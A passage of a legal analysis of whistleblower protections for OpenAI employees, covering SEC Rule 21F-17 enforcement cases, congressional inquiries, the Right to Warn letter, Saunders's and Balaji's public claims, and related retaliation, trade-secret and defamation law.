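Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman with three questions to answer by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and for copies of the new agreements if it had. He asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how each had ended.

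The question about permission was the most useful of the three. If employees had asked for consent and OpenAI had ruled on their requests, the company could hardly say that the consent clause was not applied in practice. An answer of "none" would have been harder to interpret, because an employee who is nervous about asking her employer for permission to contact a regulator may not contact the regulator at all.

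OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a Washington Post report. She added, "We voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May". Her statement went further than the company's 23 May memo, which had made an exception for mutual clauses. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, and that it had never used them.

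Those statements partly answer Grassley's question about the contract terms but do not address his other two questions. His spokeswoman said at the time that OpenAI had not yet handed over the documents his staff wanted. No written reply to his letter appears to have become public since.

Five U.S. senators, four Democrats and an independent, had sent Altman a longer list of questions on 22 July 2024. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to drop any other term that could penalise staff for speaking publicly, such as exclusion from share sales. These five were concerned with public criticism, while Grassley and the whistleblowers were concerned with reports to the government, the only speech the SEC's rule covers.

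### How Rule 21F-17(a) works

The rule has been in force since August 2011. Its main provision bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. The text gives the example of enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communications.

The words "no person" cover companies of every size, listed or not, and the people who run them. The rule protects "an individual", which is wider than "an employee", so former employees and investors are on the same footing as current staff. In January 2024 a unit of JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements it had made with its clients, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024).

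The SEC has found impediments in fairly ordinary contract language. Its first such case, in 2015, concerned the engineering company KBR, which made witnesses in internal investigations sign a promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. The investment firm D.E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 because it barred staff from giving confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC, according to Legal Dive. The games company Activision Blizzard had departing employees promise to tell the company if a regulator contacted them. It paid $35 million, though that sum also settled a separate charge about its disclosure controls.

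The SEC did not have to show in any of these cases that somebody had kept quiet. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), which settled a case against the shoe retailer, explains why most clearly. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees signed agreements in return for severance pay. The agreements let them file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations, but required them to give up "the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted. The SEC did not know of anyone who had stayed silent because of the clause, or of any attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it. It still found a violation, reasoning that Congress had chosen to use money to encourage people to come forward and Foot Locker had paid employees to give up that money.

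The sums are large enough to make that reasoning plausible. A whistleblower can receive between 10 and 30 percent of what the government collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, an average of about $2.4 million each. Someone who expects to lose her career in AI by reporting her employer might well want to know that such an award is possible.

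Still, a company could contest this reading. The rule protects communication with the SEC, and an employee who has waived an award can still contact the agency. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court read the Dodd-Frank Act literally even though the result discouraged internal reports, and a defendant would ask a court to read the rule the same way. The SEC would answer that "impede" means "hinder", and that a company can hinder an employee without stopping her. The SEC's argument seems stronger. But no court has tested it, because the companies accused over award waivers have settled, as the law firm Troutman (2026) points out. For most of them, a settlement was much cheaper than a lawsuit.

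### Monolith Resources, a private company

OpenAI had no listed shares in 2024, so a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 would have failed at the outset. Rule 21F-17 applies whether or not a company's shares are listed. The best precedent is the SEC's case against Monolith Resources, a privately held clean-technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees.

From February 2020 to March 2023, 22 departing Monolith employees signed agreements that preserved their right to take part in government investigations. But the agreements denied them "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" awarded by an agency, according to National Law Review's *SEC Levies Six-Figure Fine Against Private Company*. The SEC (2023) held that this removed a financial incentive to contact its staff. Monolith paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. In setting the amount,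 the SEC took into account Monolith's letters telling former employees that they could accept awards. CFO Dive reported that the SEC knew of nobody who had been deterred, as with Foot Locker.

Monolith's agreement also had standard language saying that nothing in it limited an employee's right to go to the authorities. The law firm Wiley, in *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, quotes this language as the sort that many employers had assumed was safe. It did not help Monolith, because the sentence about money partly undid that protection.

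Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* describes Monolith as the first privately held company, other than brokers and investment advisers, to be charged under the rule. Kohn's firm has an interest in a broad reading of the rule, but the SEC also reads it broadly on this point. The director of its Denver office said when he announced the case that "both private and public companies" had to comply. Private companies can defraud their investors too, and the SEC needs to hear about it when they do. This reasoning applies to OpenAI, which had many outside investors.

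### OpenAI's clauses beside the SEC's earlier cases

The agreements that the whistleblowers attached to their complaint are not public. The closest public document is the General Release that Vox published in May 2024, which matches only some of the allegations.

| Alleged term | Closest SEC case | OpenAI's General Release |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption for reports to the SEC | D.E. Shaw | Has one: paragraph 5 lets the employee give information to any agency |
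| Company's consent needed | KBR | Hard to square with paragraph 5 |
| Secrecy about the agreement itself | JPMorgan | Present in paragraph 10, though paragraph 5 probably still allows a report |
| Duty to tell the company about regulators | Activision | Known only from the allegation |
| Waiver of awards | Monolith, Foot Locker | Partly present: paragraph 5 waives payment from a claim an agency brings on the employee's behalf |

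One explanation is that the complaint rests mainly on documents other than the release that Vox published. The letter refers to "prior NDAs" and to contracts that staff signed to get a job or severance pay, and OpenAI offered no severance in that release. If OpenAI's agreements once required employees to get its consent before talking to the government, the SEC would have a strong case, because it has charged companies for such terms since 2015.

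On the published release alone, the SEC's case would rest on the waiver, and OpenAI would have a respectable defence. An SEC award is a share of the penalties the agency collects for the government, not compensation it wins for an employee, so a careful lawyer might conclude that paragraph 5 did not waive awards. Foot Locker could not have argued this, since its waiver covered any award from a charge the employee filed herself. Monolith perhaps could have, because "money damages" is also an odd description of a whistleblower award, yet the SEC still charged it. A departing engineer with seven days to sign is unlikely to notice the distinction. The SEC would probably treat OpenAI's waiver as a violation too, though a less clear one than Foot Locker's.

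The changes OpenAI made to its agreements in May 2024 would not have protected it from a charge over earlier ones. Foot Locker began removing its waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, and still paid. In any case, OpenAI publicly withdrew only the ban on criticism and the threat to equity. Bourgeois said in August that the company had "updated our documents accordingly", but it is unclear whether those updates covered the waiver.

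The fine might be small. Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each person who signed, and Monolith paid a little over $10,000. At those rates, a hypothetical company with 300 signatories would owe between $300,000 and about $3 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. Former employees could not be sure which of their promises were still binding, so an order to write to all of them would probably have helped them more than a fine.

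### What an employee gets from the rule

Employees cannot sue or collect damages under Rule 21F-17, which only the SEC enforces. Foot Locker's penalty went to the US Treasury, and the 148 people who had signed got nothing from the order. Even someone who reports an illegal clause to the SEC may not receive an award, because a penalty of $148,000 is far below the $1 million needed for one.

The rule also does not protect conversations with a reporter, a member of Congress or the Federal Trade Commission, and it does not cover reports to the SEC about dangers unrelated to securities.

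It may help her indirectly, though. The Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or its rules, so if OpenAI had sued a former employee for talking to the SEC, she could have used that as a defence. Her waiver of an award would probably have been unenforceable for the same reason. The clause can still do harm, because someone who believes it binds her will comply with it.

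Reporting the clause to the SEC can also protect an employee against retaliation. Rule 21F-17 is a securities rule, so an employee who tells the SEC that her contract violates it is reporting a possible securities violation. If her belief is reasonable and she follows the SEC's procedure, she meets the narrow definition of "whistleblower" that Paul Somers did not, and the Dodd-Frank ban on retaliation applies from then on. Any current OpenAI employee among the complainants of June 2024 probably had this protection, though no court has ruled on it in their case. The protection covers only retaliation for that report, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from firing the same person for an unrelated complaint about a dangerous model.

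### When a safety problem is a securities problem

Private companies do not file annual reports with the SEC, but the main federal ban on securities fraud applies to the sale of any security. The SEC accused the blood-testing company Theranos of fraud in 2018 while it was privately held. In June 2024, the same month as the OpenAI complaint, it charged the founder of Joonko, a private start-up that sold AI recruitment software, with lying to investors about its customers and technology.

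A company's statement about safety counts as securities fraud only if it is false or misleading, material, and made in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The SEC must usually also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, although some of its charges require only negligence.

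Suppose that a private AI company is raising money. It tells investors in a presentation that outside experts tested its new model and found that it gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, but an engineer knows that the company cancelled the test. She has good grounds to suspect securities fraud. The claim is specific and false, the company is using it to sell shares, and an investor would care, if only because exposure of the falsehood could delay the model or bring lawsuits. The company may not impede her from reporting this to the SEC, and the Dodd-Frank Act forbids it to punish her for doing so.

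If the presentation doesn't mention testing, she has much less to report to the SEC, even though the danger to the public is just as great. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, decided in April 2024, the Supreme Court held that silence alone is not a misleading statement under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. Under that part of the rule, leaving out a fact is actionable only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Her worry that the model could help a terrorist is then only a safety concern, which the SEC has no particular role in addressing.

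The hard cases lie between these two. A slogan such as "safety comes first" is too vague for most judges to call false. A sentence such as "we test every model thoroughly before release" is more concrete, and it could mislead if the company had cut the testing to a few days. OpenAI's testing of its GPT-4o model is a possible example. On 12 July 2024, the day before the whistleblowers' letter became public, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had "squeezed" the model's safety testing into a week to meet a launch date, which some staff thought inconsistent with its pledge to the White House. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful. To make this a securities matter, an employee would have needed to know what OpenAI had told its investors about testing. The White House pledge might count if the company had repeated it to investors when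 selling them securities, but otherwise its connection to securities law is weak.

Few safety researchers see what their company tells investors, and the finance staff who know what the presentation contains do not usually know how the tests went. This practical obstacle is not apparent from the text of the law. The rule helps somewhat because it protects communication about a "possible" violation, so a researcher can tell the SEC what happened in the laboratory and leave the agency to obtain the presentation.

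The SEC had apparently begun investigating OpenAI before the complaint. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the agency was examining whether the company had misled investors around the time the board removed Altman. If OpenAI had answered Grassley's question about SEC investigations, it would have brought this one into the open.

A stock market listing would change the legal position considerably. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC but had not decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company that offers shares to the public must describe its main risks in writing, so leaving out a known danger can itself be a violation. Section 806 would eventually cover OpenAI's staff too. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal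 Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* reports that state attorneys general had already asked the SEC to examine the company's offering documents closely, though their concerns included conflicts of interest among its leaders.

### What the SEC did with the complaint

As of December 2026, no outcome is public, and the SEC has announced no charges against OpenAI or settlement with it over these agreements. Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC representative told reporters that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

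The SEC's silence is weak evidence either way. The SEC investigates in private and often closes a case without announcing it. It can also be slow. For example, it charged Foot Locker almost two years after the company stopped using the waiver. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it has until April 2029 for a release signed in April 2024.

The SEC's willingness to bring such cases has changed. Under Gensler it brought many of them. In September 2024, two months after Kohn's letter became public, it settled with seven companies for a combined $3 million or more, partly over award waivers, the National Law Review reported. On 16 January 2025, days before Gensler left, it settled with the investment firm Two Sigma for $90 million, but that penalty also covered the firm's failure to fix known weaknesses in its investment models, according to the National Law Review's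 *SEC Charges Two Sigma*.

The next such case, against Foot Locker, came sixteen months later and was the first under the new chair, Paul Atkins. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes it as a sign of "clear continuity". The law firm Pillsbury also finds it notable that the SEC acted despite the company's cooperation and without any apparent fraud or harm to investors. The order does show that the current SEC accepts the theory behind the OpenAI complaint. But it is the only such case in more than a year of Atkins's term, which is a slower pace than before, and the penalty was modest.

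The wider figures are consistent with this. The SEC (2026) brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, which Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* puts at 22 percent fewer than the year before. The agency said it prioritizes fraud, market manipulation and other serious misconduct, and gives weight to how badly investors were hurt. A contract clause that OpenAI has stopped using, and that nobody is known to have obeyed, would not be a high priority by those criteria. The value of whistleblower awards more than doubled over the same period, but awards go to people whose information led to successful cases, often begun years earlier, so they are weak evidence of how actively the agency polices exit agreements.

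Kohn's letter relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which he argued required every agency, including the SEC, to help reduce the technology's risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rule 21F-17 never depended on it, so the legal case against OpenAI's old agreements is about as strong as it was in 2024. The SEC could still bring a charge, but that now looks unlikely unless it finds something worse in the agreements than the public has seen.

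## Public claims by former OpenAI employees, 2024–2025

The insiders who complained to the SEC did so anonymously and in confidence, but other OpenAI employees went public in 2024. Some signed an open letter in June, William Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and Suchir Balaji told The New York Times in October that the company had broken copyright law. Everyone from OpenAI who spoke by name had already left the company, so most of whistleblower law was of little use to them, whatever they said.

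### The letter, the testimony and the copyright claim

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter on the website Right to Warn. Eleven of them worked at OpenAI or had done so. The other two were a current and a former researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, but the four who still worked at OpenAI did not. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

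1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not use vested equity to punish it.
2. Give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let them raise these concerns with the public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

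The signatories accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first once a company had one, but wrote that staff should remain free to go to the public until then. OpenAI had already partly met the first principle by releasing most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses twelve days earlier. The fourth principle went far beyond the protections in California law.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried its signatories "are not yet regulated". That is a fair description of California's section 1102.5, but a less accurate one of the laws in New York and Illinois, which also cover some dangers even when no law is broken.

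Some signatories also gave interviews. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo and Saunders warned that OpenAI was in a "reckless" race for dominance, and that Carroll Wainwright said people should not trust it "when it promises to do the right thing later". OpenAI told The New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the technology was crucial.

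Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, partly on the superalignment team, before resigning in February 2024. He testified under oath on 17 September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said OpenAI had repeatedly "prioritized deployment over rigor" when testing for dangerous capabilities, and might miss one in a future model. He asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. OpenAI had already rejected Aschenbrenner's similar description of its security.

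Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped gather the internet data used to build ChatGPT. At first he assumed the company could use any data it found online, according to a New York Times report carried by The Japan Times (2024). After ChatGPT came out, he thought harder about the question and concluded that OpenAI's use of copyrighted work broke the law. He left in August 2024 and spoke to the New York Times that October. He died in November 2024, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, according to Fortune (2024).

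The table applies the five questions to each public claim, using section 1102.5(b), the broadest law available to the former employees. The answers are estimates because none of these people is known to have brought a retaliation case.

| Question | Right to warn letter | Saunders's testimony | Balaji's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer covered? | Yes, for OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Person covered? | Current employees only | Doubtful: he had left seven months earlier | Doubtful: he had left two months earlier |
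| Subject covered? | No, mostly unregulated risks | Probably not | Probably, as a suspected breach of the Copyright Act |
| Recipient covered? | No, the public | Yes, a public body holding a hearing | No, a newspaper |
| Punished for it? | Not as far as is known | Not as far as is known | Not as far as is known |

Saunders made his claims to a recipient the statute covers, but most of what he said probably fell outside its subject matter. Balaji's claims were on a suitable subject, but he took them to a newspaper, which is not a covered recipient.

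### What retaliation law offers people who have left

Retaliation law mainly protects people's jobs, and these speakers had resigned. An employee who resigns can sometimes sue as though the company had fired her, but the California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994) that the employer must have made her working conditions intolerable. Illegal conduct at the company does not meet that standard by itself. Balaji said he left because he had realised that OpenAI was breaking the law, which makes his departure an ordinary resignation under *Turner*.

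A company can still harm a former employee by giving her a bad reference, warning other employers against her, or suing her. Whether retaliation law covers these acts depends largely on whether the word "employee" in the statute includes former employees, and courts have answered differently for different statutes.

The leading case is *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), which concerned the federal law against workplace discrimination. After Shell fired Charles Robinson, he filed a discrimination charge. He said the company retaliated by giving him a bad reference. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "employees" in that law includes former employees. Otherwise a company could deter people from complaining by threatening to harm their careers after they left.

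Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the False Claims Act, which protects people who expose fraud on the government, covers retaliation against former employees. In *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2018), a campus director resigned and promised not to disparage her college. She later complained to its accreditor, and the college sued her for breaking her promise. The Tenth Circuit held that she could not claim the lawsuit was retaliation, because the Act protected only people who were employees when the retaliation happened. In *Felten v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2021), the Sixth Circuit let a doctor pursue a claim that his former hospital had blacklisted him. Neither decision binds California's courts.

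The California Supreme Court has not decided whether section 1102.5 protects former employees. It reads the Labor Code liberally, so it might well follow *Robinson* and protect someone who reported a violation while employed and faced retaliation after leaving. A person who first speaks up after leaving has a weaker case, because the statute describes a disclosure by an employee. Saunders and Balaji were in this position, at least for their public statements.

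California also has a law against blacklisting, which applies to people who resigned as well as those the company fired. Section 1050 of the Labor Code makes it a crime to use a misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting a job, and section 1054 lets the employee sue for three times their losses. Because both sections require a misrepresentation, they would not help a former employee if OpenAI truthfully told another laboratory that he had testified against it in the Senate.

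Balaji would have had more protection against retaliation by a new employer. Section 1102.5(d) forbids a company to retaliate against an employee for using his whistleblower rights in a former job. Subdivision (b) may also help, because it does not expressly require the reported violation to be the current employer's. A laboratory that fired him for having reported OpenAI to the government would therefore have run a serious legal risk. If it had declined to hire him, his legal protection would have been less certain, and he would have had trouble proving the reason.

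### Why the press usually falls outside: *Tides v. Boeing*

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reporting. From February 2007 they complained to managers about pressure to approve those controls and about outside contractors' role in the audits. A Seattle Post-Intelligencer reporter contacted both men, but at first neither responded because they hoped to settle the matter inside the company. In May Neumann spoke to her after she came to his home. In July, after a poor performance review, Tides sent her internal emails and documents. The newspaper published its story on 17 July, and Boeing fired both men that autumn for giving out company information without permission.

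In *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (2011), two auditors sued Boeing under Sarbanes-Oxley section 806, which protects employees who give information to certain listed recipients or cause it to reach them. The auditors argued that a newspaper story could eventually bring information to Congress or a regulator. Judge Silverman rejected this reading as "boundless", reasoning that it would cover a disclosure to anyone and make the list of recipients meaningless. He added that Congress had wanted information to reach people with the power to act on it.

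The auditors' earlier complaints to management did not protect them, because the appeal concerned what they had given the newspaper. An employee who reports internally, gets no result and then calls a journalist can therefore lose protection. The fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter addressed this sequence.

In the Boeing case, Stephen Kohn, who later represented the OpenAI whistleblowers before the SEC, suggested on behalf of the National Whistleblowers Center that another paragraph of section 806 might protect disclosures to the media. The judges declined to decide this because the auditors had not raised it, so the question remains open.

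*Tides* interprets a federal law that did not cover OpenAI. But section 1102.5(b) also does not list the press as a recipient of protected disclosures, so a California court would probably reason the same way about Balaji's interview.

Federal employees have broader rights. Silverman contrasted section 806 with the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers "any disclosure" of certain kinds of information, and noted that courts had applied it to disclosures to the press. The Act protects disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", unless a law or a national security order requires secrecy. A scientist at the federal AI Safety Institute who gave a newspaper much the same warning as the letter's signatories would therefore have had a reasonable claim to protection.

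The four anonymous OpenAI employees who signed the letter had one better route, the National Labor Relations Act, which allows employees acting together to take a workplace dispute to the public. Much of the letter concerned their own treatment, including non-disparagement terms, threats to equity and retaliation. These are working conditions, but the risk of human extinction is not. OpenAI could cite *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), in which the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. The letter's signatories were in a stronger position, provided they were not supervisors, because the letter openly connected its criticism of OpenAI to their treatment at work. An interview that only called OpenAI reckless would have been more like the leaflets, because it would not have made that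 connection.

### Balaji's claim and the legal-violation test

Unlike most of the people warning about catastrophic risk, Balaji could name a statute that he thought OpenAI was breaking. Training a language model involves copying text, and under the Copyright Act anyone who "violates" a copyright owner's exclusive rights is an infringer unless an exception applies. OpenAI relied on the exception for fair use. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that a company spokesperson described its methods as "protected by fair use and related principles". Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market.

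Balaji (2024) posted *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* on the day his interview appeared. He concluded that none of the four fair use factors seemed to favour OpenAI. On the market factor, he cited a study that found traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 12 percent after ChatGPT's release. He also pointed out that AI companies were paying some publishers for data, so training without a licence deprived copyright owners of possible income.

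He used information theory to estimate the amount taken. A model rarely copies a whole text, but its answers can still contain a great deal of information from its training data. He reasoned that the more predictable the answers are, the more of that information they probably contain. Under some assumptions, he estimated the share to be at least 1 − (randomness of the model's output ÷ randomness of the training text). For a few sample answers from ChatGPT, the formula gave 73 to 94 percent. He called the analysis "pretty rough" and said the figures might be too high.

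Balaji was a computer scientist, not a lawyer, and experts disagreed about whether training AI models on copyrighted works is fair use. Sag (2024) argued in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* that it generally should be if the model does not pass on the original expression to new audiences. Charlesworth (2025) argued the opposite in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*.

Judges have also disagreed. In June 2025, Judge Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use. He thought few technologies in a lifetime would be as "transformative", but Copyhype (2025) objects that the word has a narrower meaning in copyright law. Alsup's fair use ruling did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a central library. Two days later, in a case that Meta won, Judge Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

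Section 1102.5(b) requires the employee's belief to be reasonable, not correct. Some law professors and at least one federal judge partly share Balaji's belief that OpenAI broke copyright law, so it is very likely reasonable even if OpenAI eventually wins every copyright case against it. He was accusing the company of breaking a specific federal law, though it might say he merely disagreed with a business decision.

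If Balaji had told his manager in July 2024 that OpenAI was copying this material without permission and that he thought it was illegal, the statute would probably have protected him, even though the manager already knew how OpenAI collected its data and collecting it was part of Balaji's job. He could also have written to the Justice Department, which prosecutes criminal copyright infringement. It is not publicly known whether he complained inside the company before he left. When he made much the same accusation to a reporter in October, he was a former employee and did not have that protection.

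Saunders would have gained less by speaking earlier. If he had told a manager in 2023 that engineers could steal GPT-4, he would have faced the same problem as Aschenbrenner did with his memo, because no law set a security standard for model weights. He came closest to alleging a violation when he told the Senate that OpenAI "publicly claims to take security seriously" but did not make it a priority internally. That resembles a complaint of deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but the claim is vague, and he would have needed a more specific public statement by OpenAI that he knew to be false.

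### Witnesses and the brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Speaking in an official proceeding is safer than speaking to a newspaper. Section 47(b) of California's Civil Code protects witnesses from defamation liability for statements they make in a legislative or judicial proceeding that are related to it. Most states have a similar rule. The protection covers even false statements, although a witness who lies under oath can go to prison for perjury.

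Witnesses also have some protection against retaliation. Federal criminal law forbids using threats or corrupt persuasion to keep someone from testifying in court or before Congress. A civil rights statute, 42 U.S.C. 1985(2), lets witnesses in federal court sue people who conspire to injure them for giving evidence. In *Haddle v. Garrison* (1998), an at-will employee alleged that his employer's officers had arranged his firing because he cooperated with a federal fraud investigation. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even though the company could otherwise have fired him freely. The statute applies whether the witness reported a crime or only a danger. But it requires a conspiracy, and some courts treat the officers of one company as a single person, so they cannot conspire with one another.

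A subpoena also gives a witness a defense against a claim that testifying breached a confidentiality contract, because two private parties cannot agree to keep evidence from a court. Someone who testifies voluntarily is more exposed to such a claim. At the September hearing, Senator Hawley asked former OpenAI director Helen Toner to elaborate on the board's dealings with Altman. She agreed to do so only as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). She then relied mostly on incidents that the press had already reported, such as Microsoft's release of GPT-4 to users in India without approval from a joint safety board.

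In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, named Balaji in a court filing as someone with relevant documents. He might have given evidence in that case, with far more protection than he had when he spoke to the newspaper.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. An amicus brief lets people outside a case offer the judge information or arguments. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, alleged that the company and Altman had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Four of the former employees, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wainwright and Jacob Hilton, had signed the right to warn letter. The twelve argued that a restructuring that took away the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in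 Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, added a personal declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI did not directly address his claims. The company said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. Markov told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

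Markov's claim that Altman lied about a specific subject would have been an obvious target for a defamation suit if made in an interview, but the privilege probably protected it in a court filing. The California Supreme Court held in *Silberg v. Anderson* (1990) that the privilege covers statements by litigants "or other participants authorized by law" that have some logical connection to the case. OpenAI could have argued that someone the judge has not admitted to the case is not a participant. But the rules let outsiders ask for permission, and it would be strange if they lost the privilege because the judge later refused.

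The judge refused the brief. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al*, wrote in a footnote on 1 May that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues before her. At that stage she was deciding whether Musk's claims were legally adequate, so new evidence from people outside the case was of little use to her.

In May 2026, Musk's lawyers called one of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, to testify at the trial. Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, was one of three witnesses that day who suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the former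 employees were right about the mission.

### Confidentiality contracts and trade secrets

OpenAI is not known to have sued any of these former employees, but they could not have been sure it wouldn't. Even those free to criticise the company were bound by their original confidentiality agreements, which covered the details that would have made their warnings most convincing.

Section 12964.5 of the Government Code might have helped Balaji more than the others, because it stops some agreements from silencing employees about unlawful acts in the workplace, and he alleged a violation of copyright law. Someone who published confidential test results to show that a model was dangerous could not easily use this argument. Her best defence would be that the information was not really confidential.

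A company can also sue over trade secrets, even if the former employee signed nothing. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished training methods would usually qualify, and a detailed list of training data might too. The owner can ask for a court order and compensation. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, the owner can also ask for extra damages of up to twice the compensation, plus legal fees.

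The same Act created the trade-secret immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law in two main situations. The first is when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The second is when they disclose it in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. Individuals who sue their employer for retaliation over a report may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case under similar conditions.

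This would have let Balaji give the Justice Department, but not The New York Times, a confidential list of the copyrighted works in OpenAI's training data. In his essay, he avoided disclosing confidential information by writing that ChatGPT's training data "is not publicly known" and relying on published studies.

Saunders could not have used the immunity to describe OpenAI's security weaknesses in detail at the hearing, because it was public. A private briefing for a senator might have met the confidentiality requirement, but he would also have needed to suspect a violation of law. Like section 1102.5, the immunity does not cover disclosing a secret that reveals only a lawful danger. Saunders described the weaknesses in general terms, explaining to the senators why they mattered without revealing how to exploit them.

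Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that explains it, in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information. This applies to contracts made or updated since 11 May 2016. A company that omits the notice can still sue, but it cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees under the federal Act from a person who did not receive it. The penalty is fairly mild, because an employee who has never heard of the immunity may stay silent, and the company then loses nothing.

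The immunity does not always end a case quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused his request to dismiss the case based on the immunity, because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report a violation. An employee who takes boxes of files therefore runs a greater risk than one who takes only what shows the suspected crime. The statute's wording also covers only trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract, although courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime to the authorities.

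### Defamation and early dismissal

To win a defamation case, OpenAI would have to prove that a speaker made a false statement of fact that harmed its reputation. Because it is a prominent company in a public debate, it would probably also have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. Calling the company "reckless" is mostly opinion. Balaji's view that OpenAI broke the law was a legal conclusion, and he had published his reasons for it. Claiming that a particular safety test never took place would be much riskier, because a court can establish whether it did.

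Defending against even a hopeless lawsuit can cost a former employee a lot of money. California's anti-SLAPP law (section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure), named for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", lets defendants seek to have such suits stopped early. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from protected speech, which includes testimony to a legislature and public statements on an issue of public interest. The company that sued must then show, with evidence, that it has a realistic case. If it cannot, the judge strikes the claim, and the company normally has to pay the defendant's legal fees.

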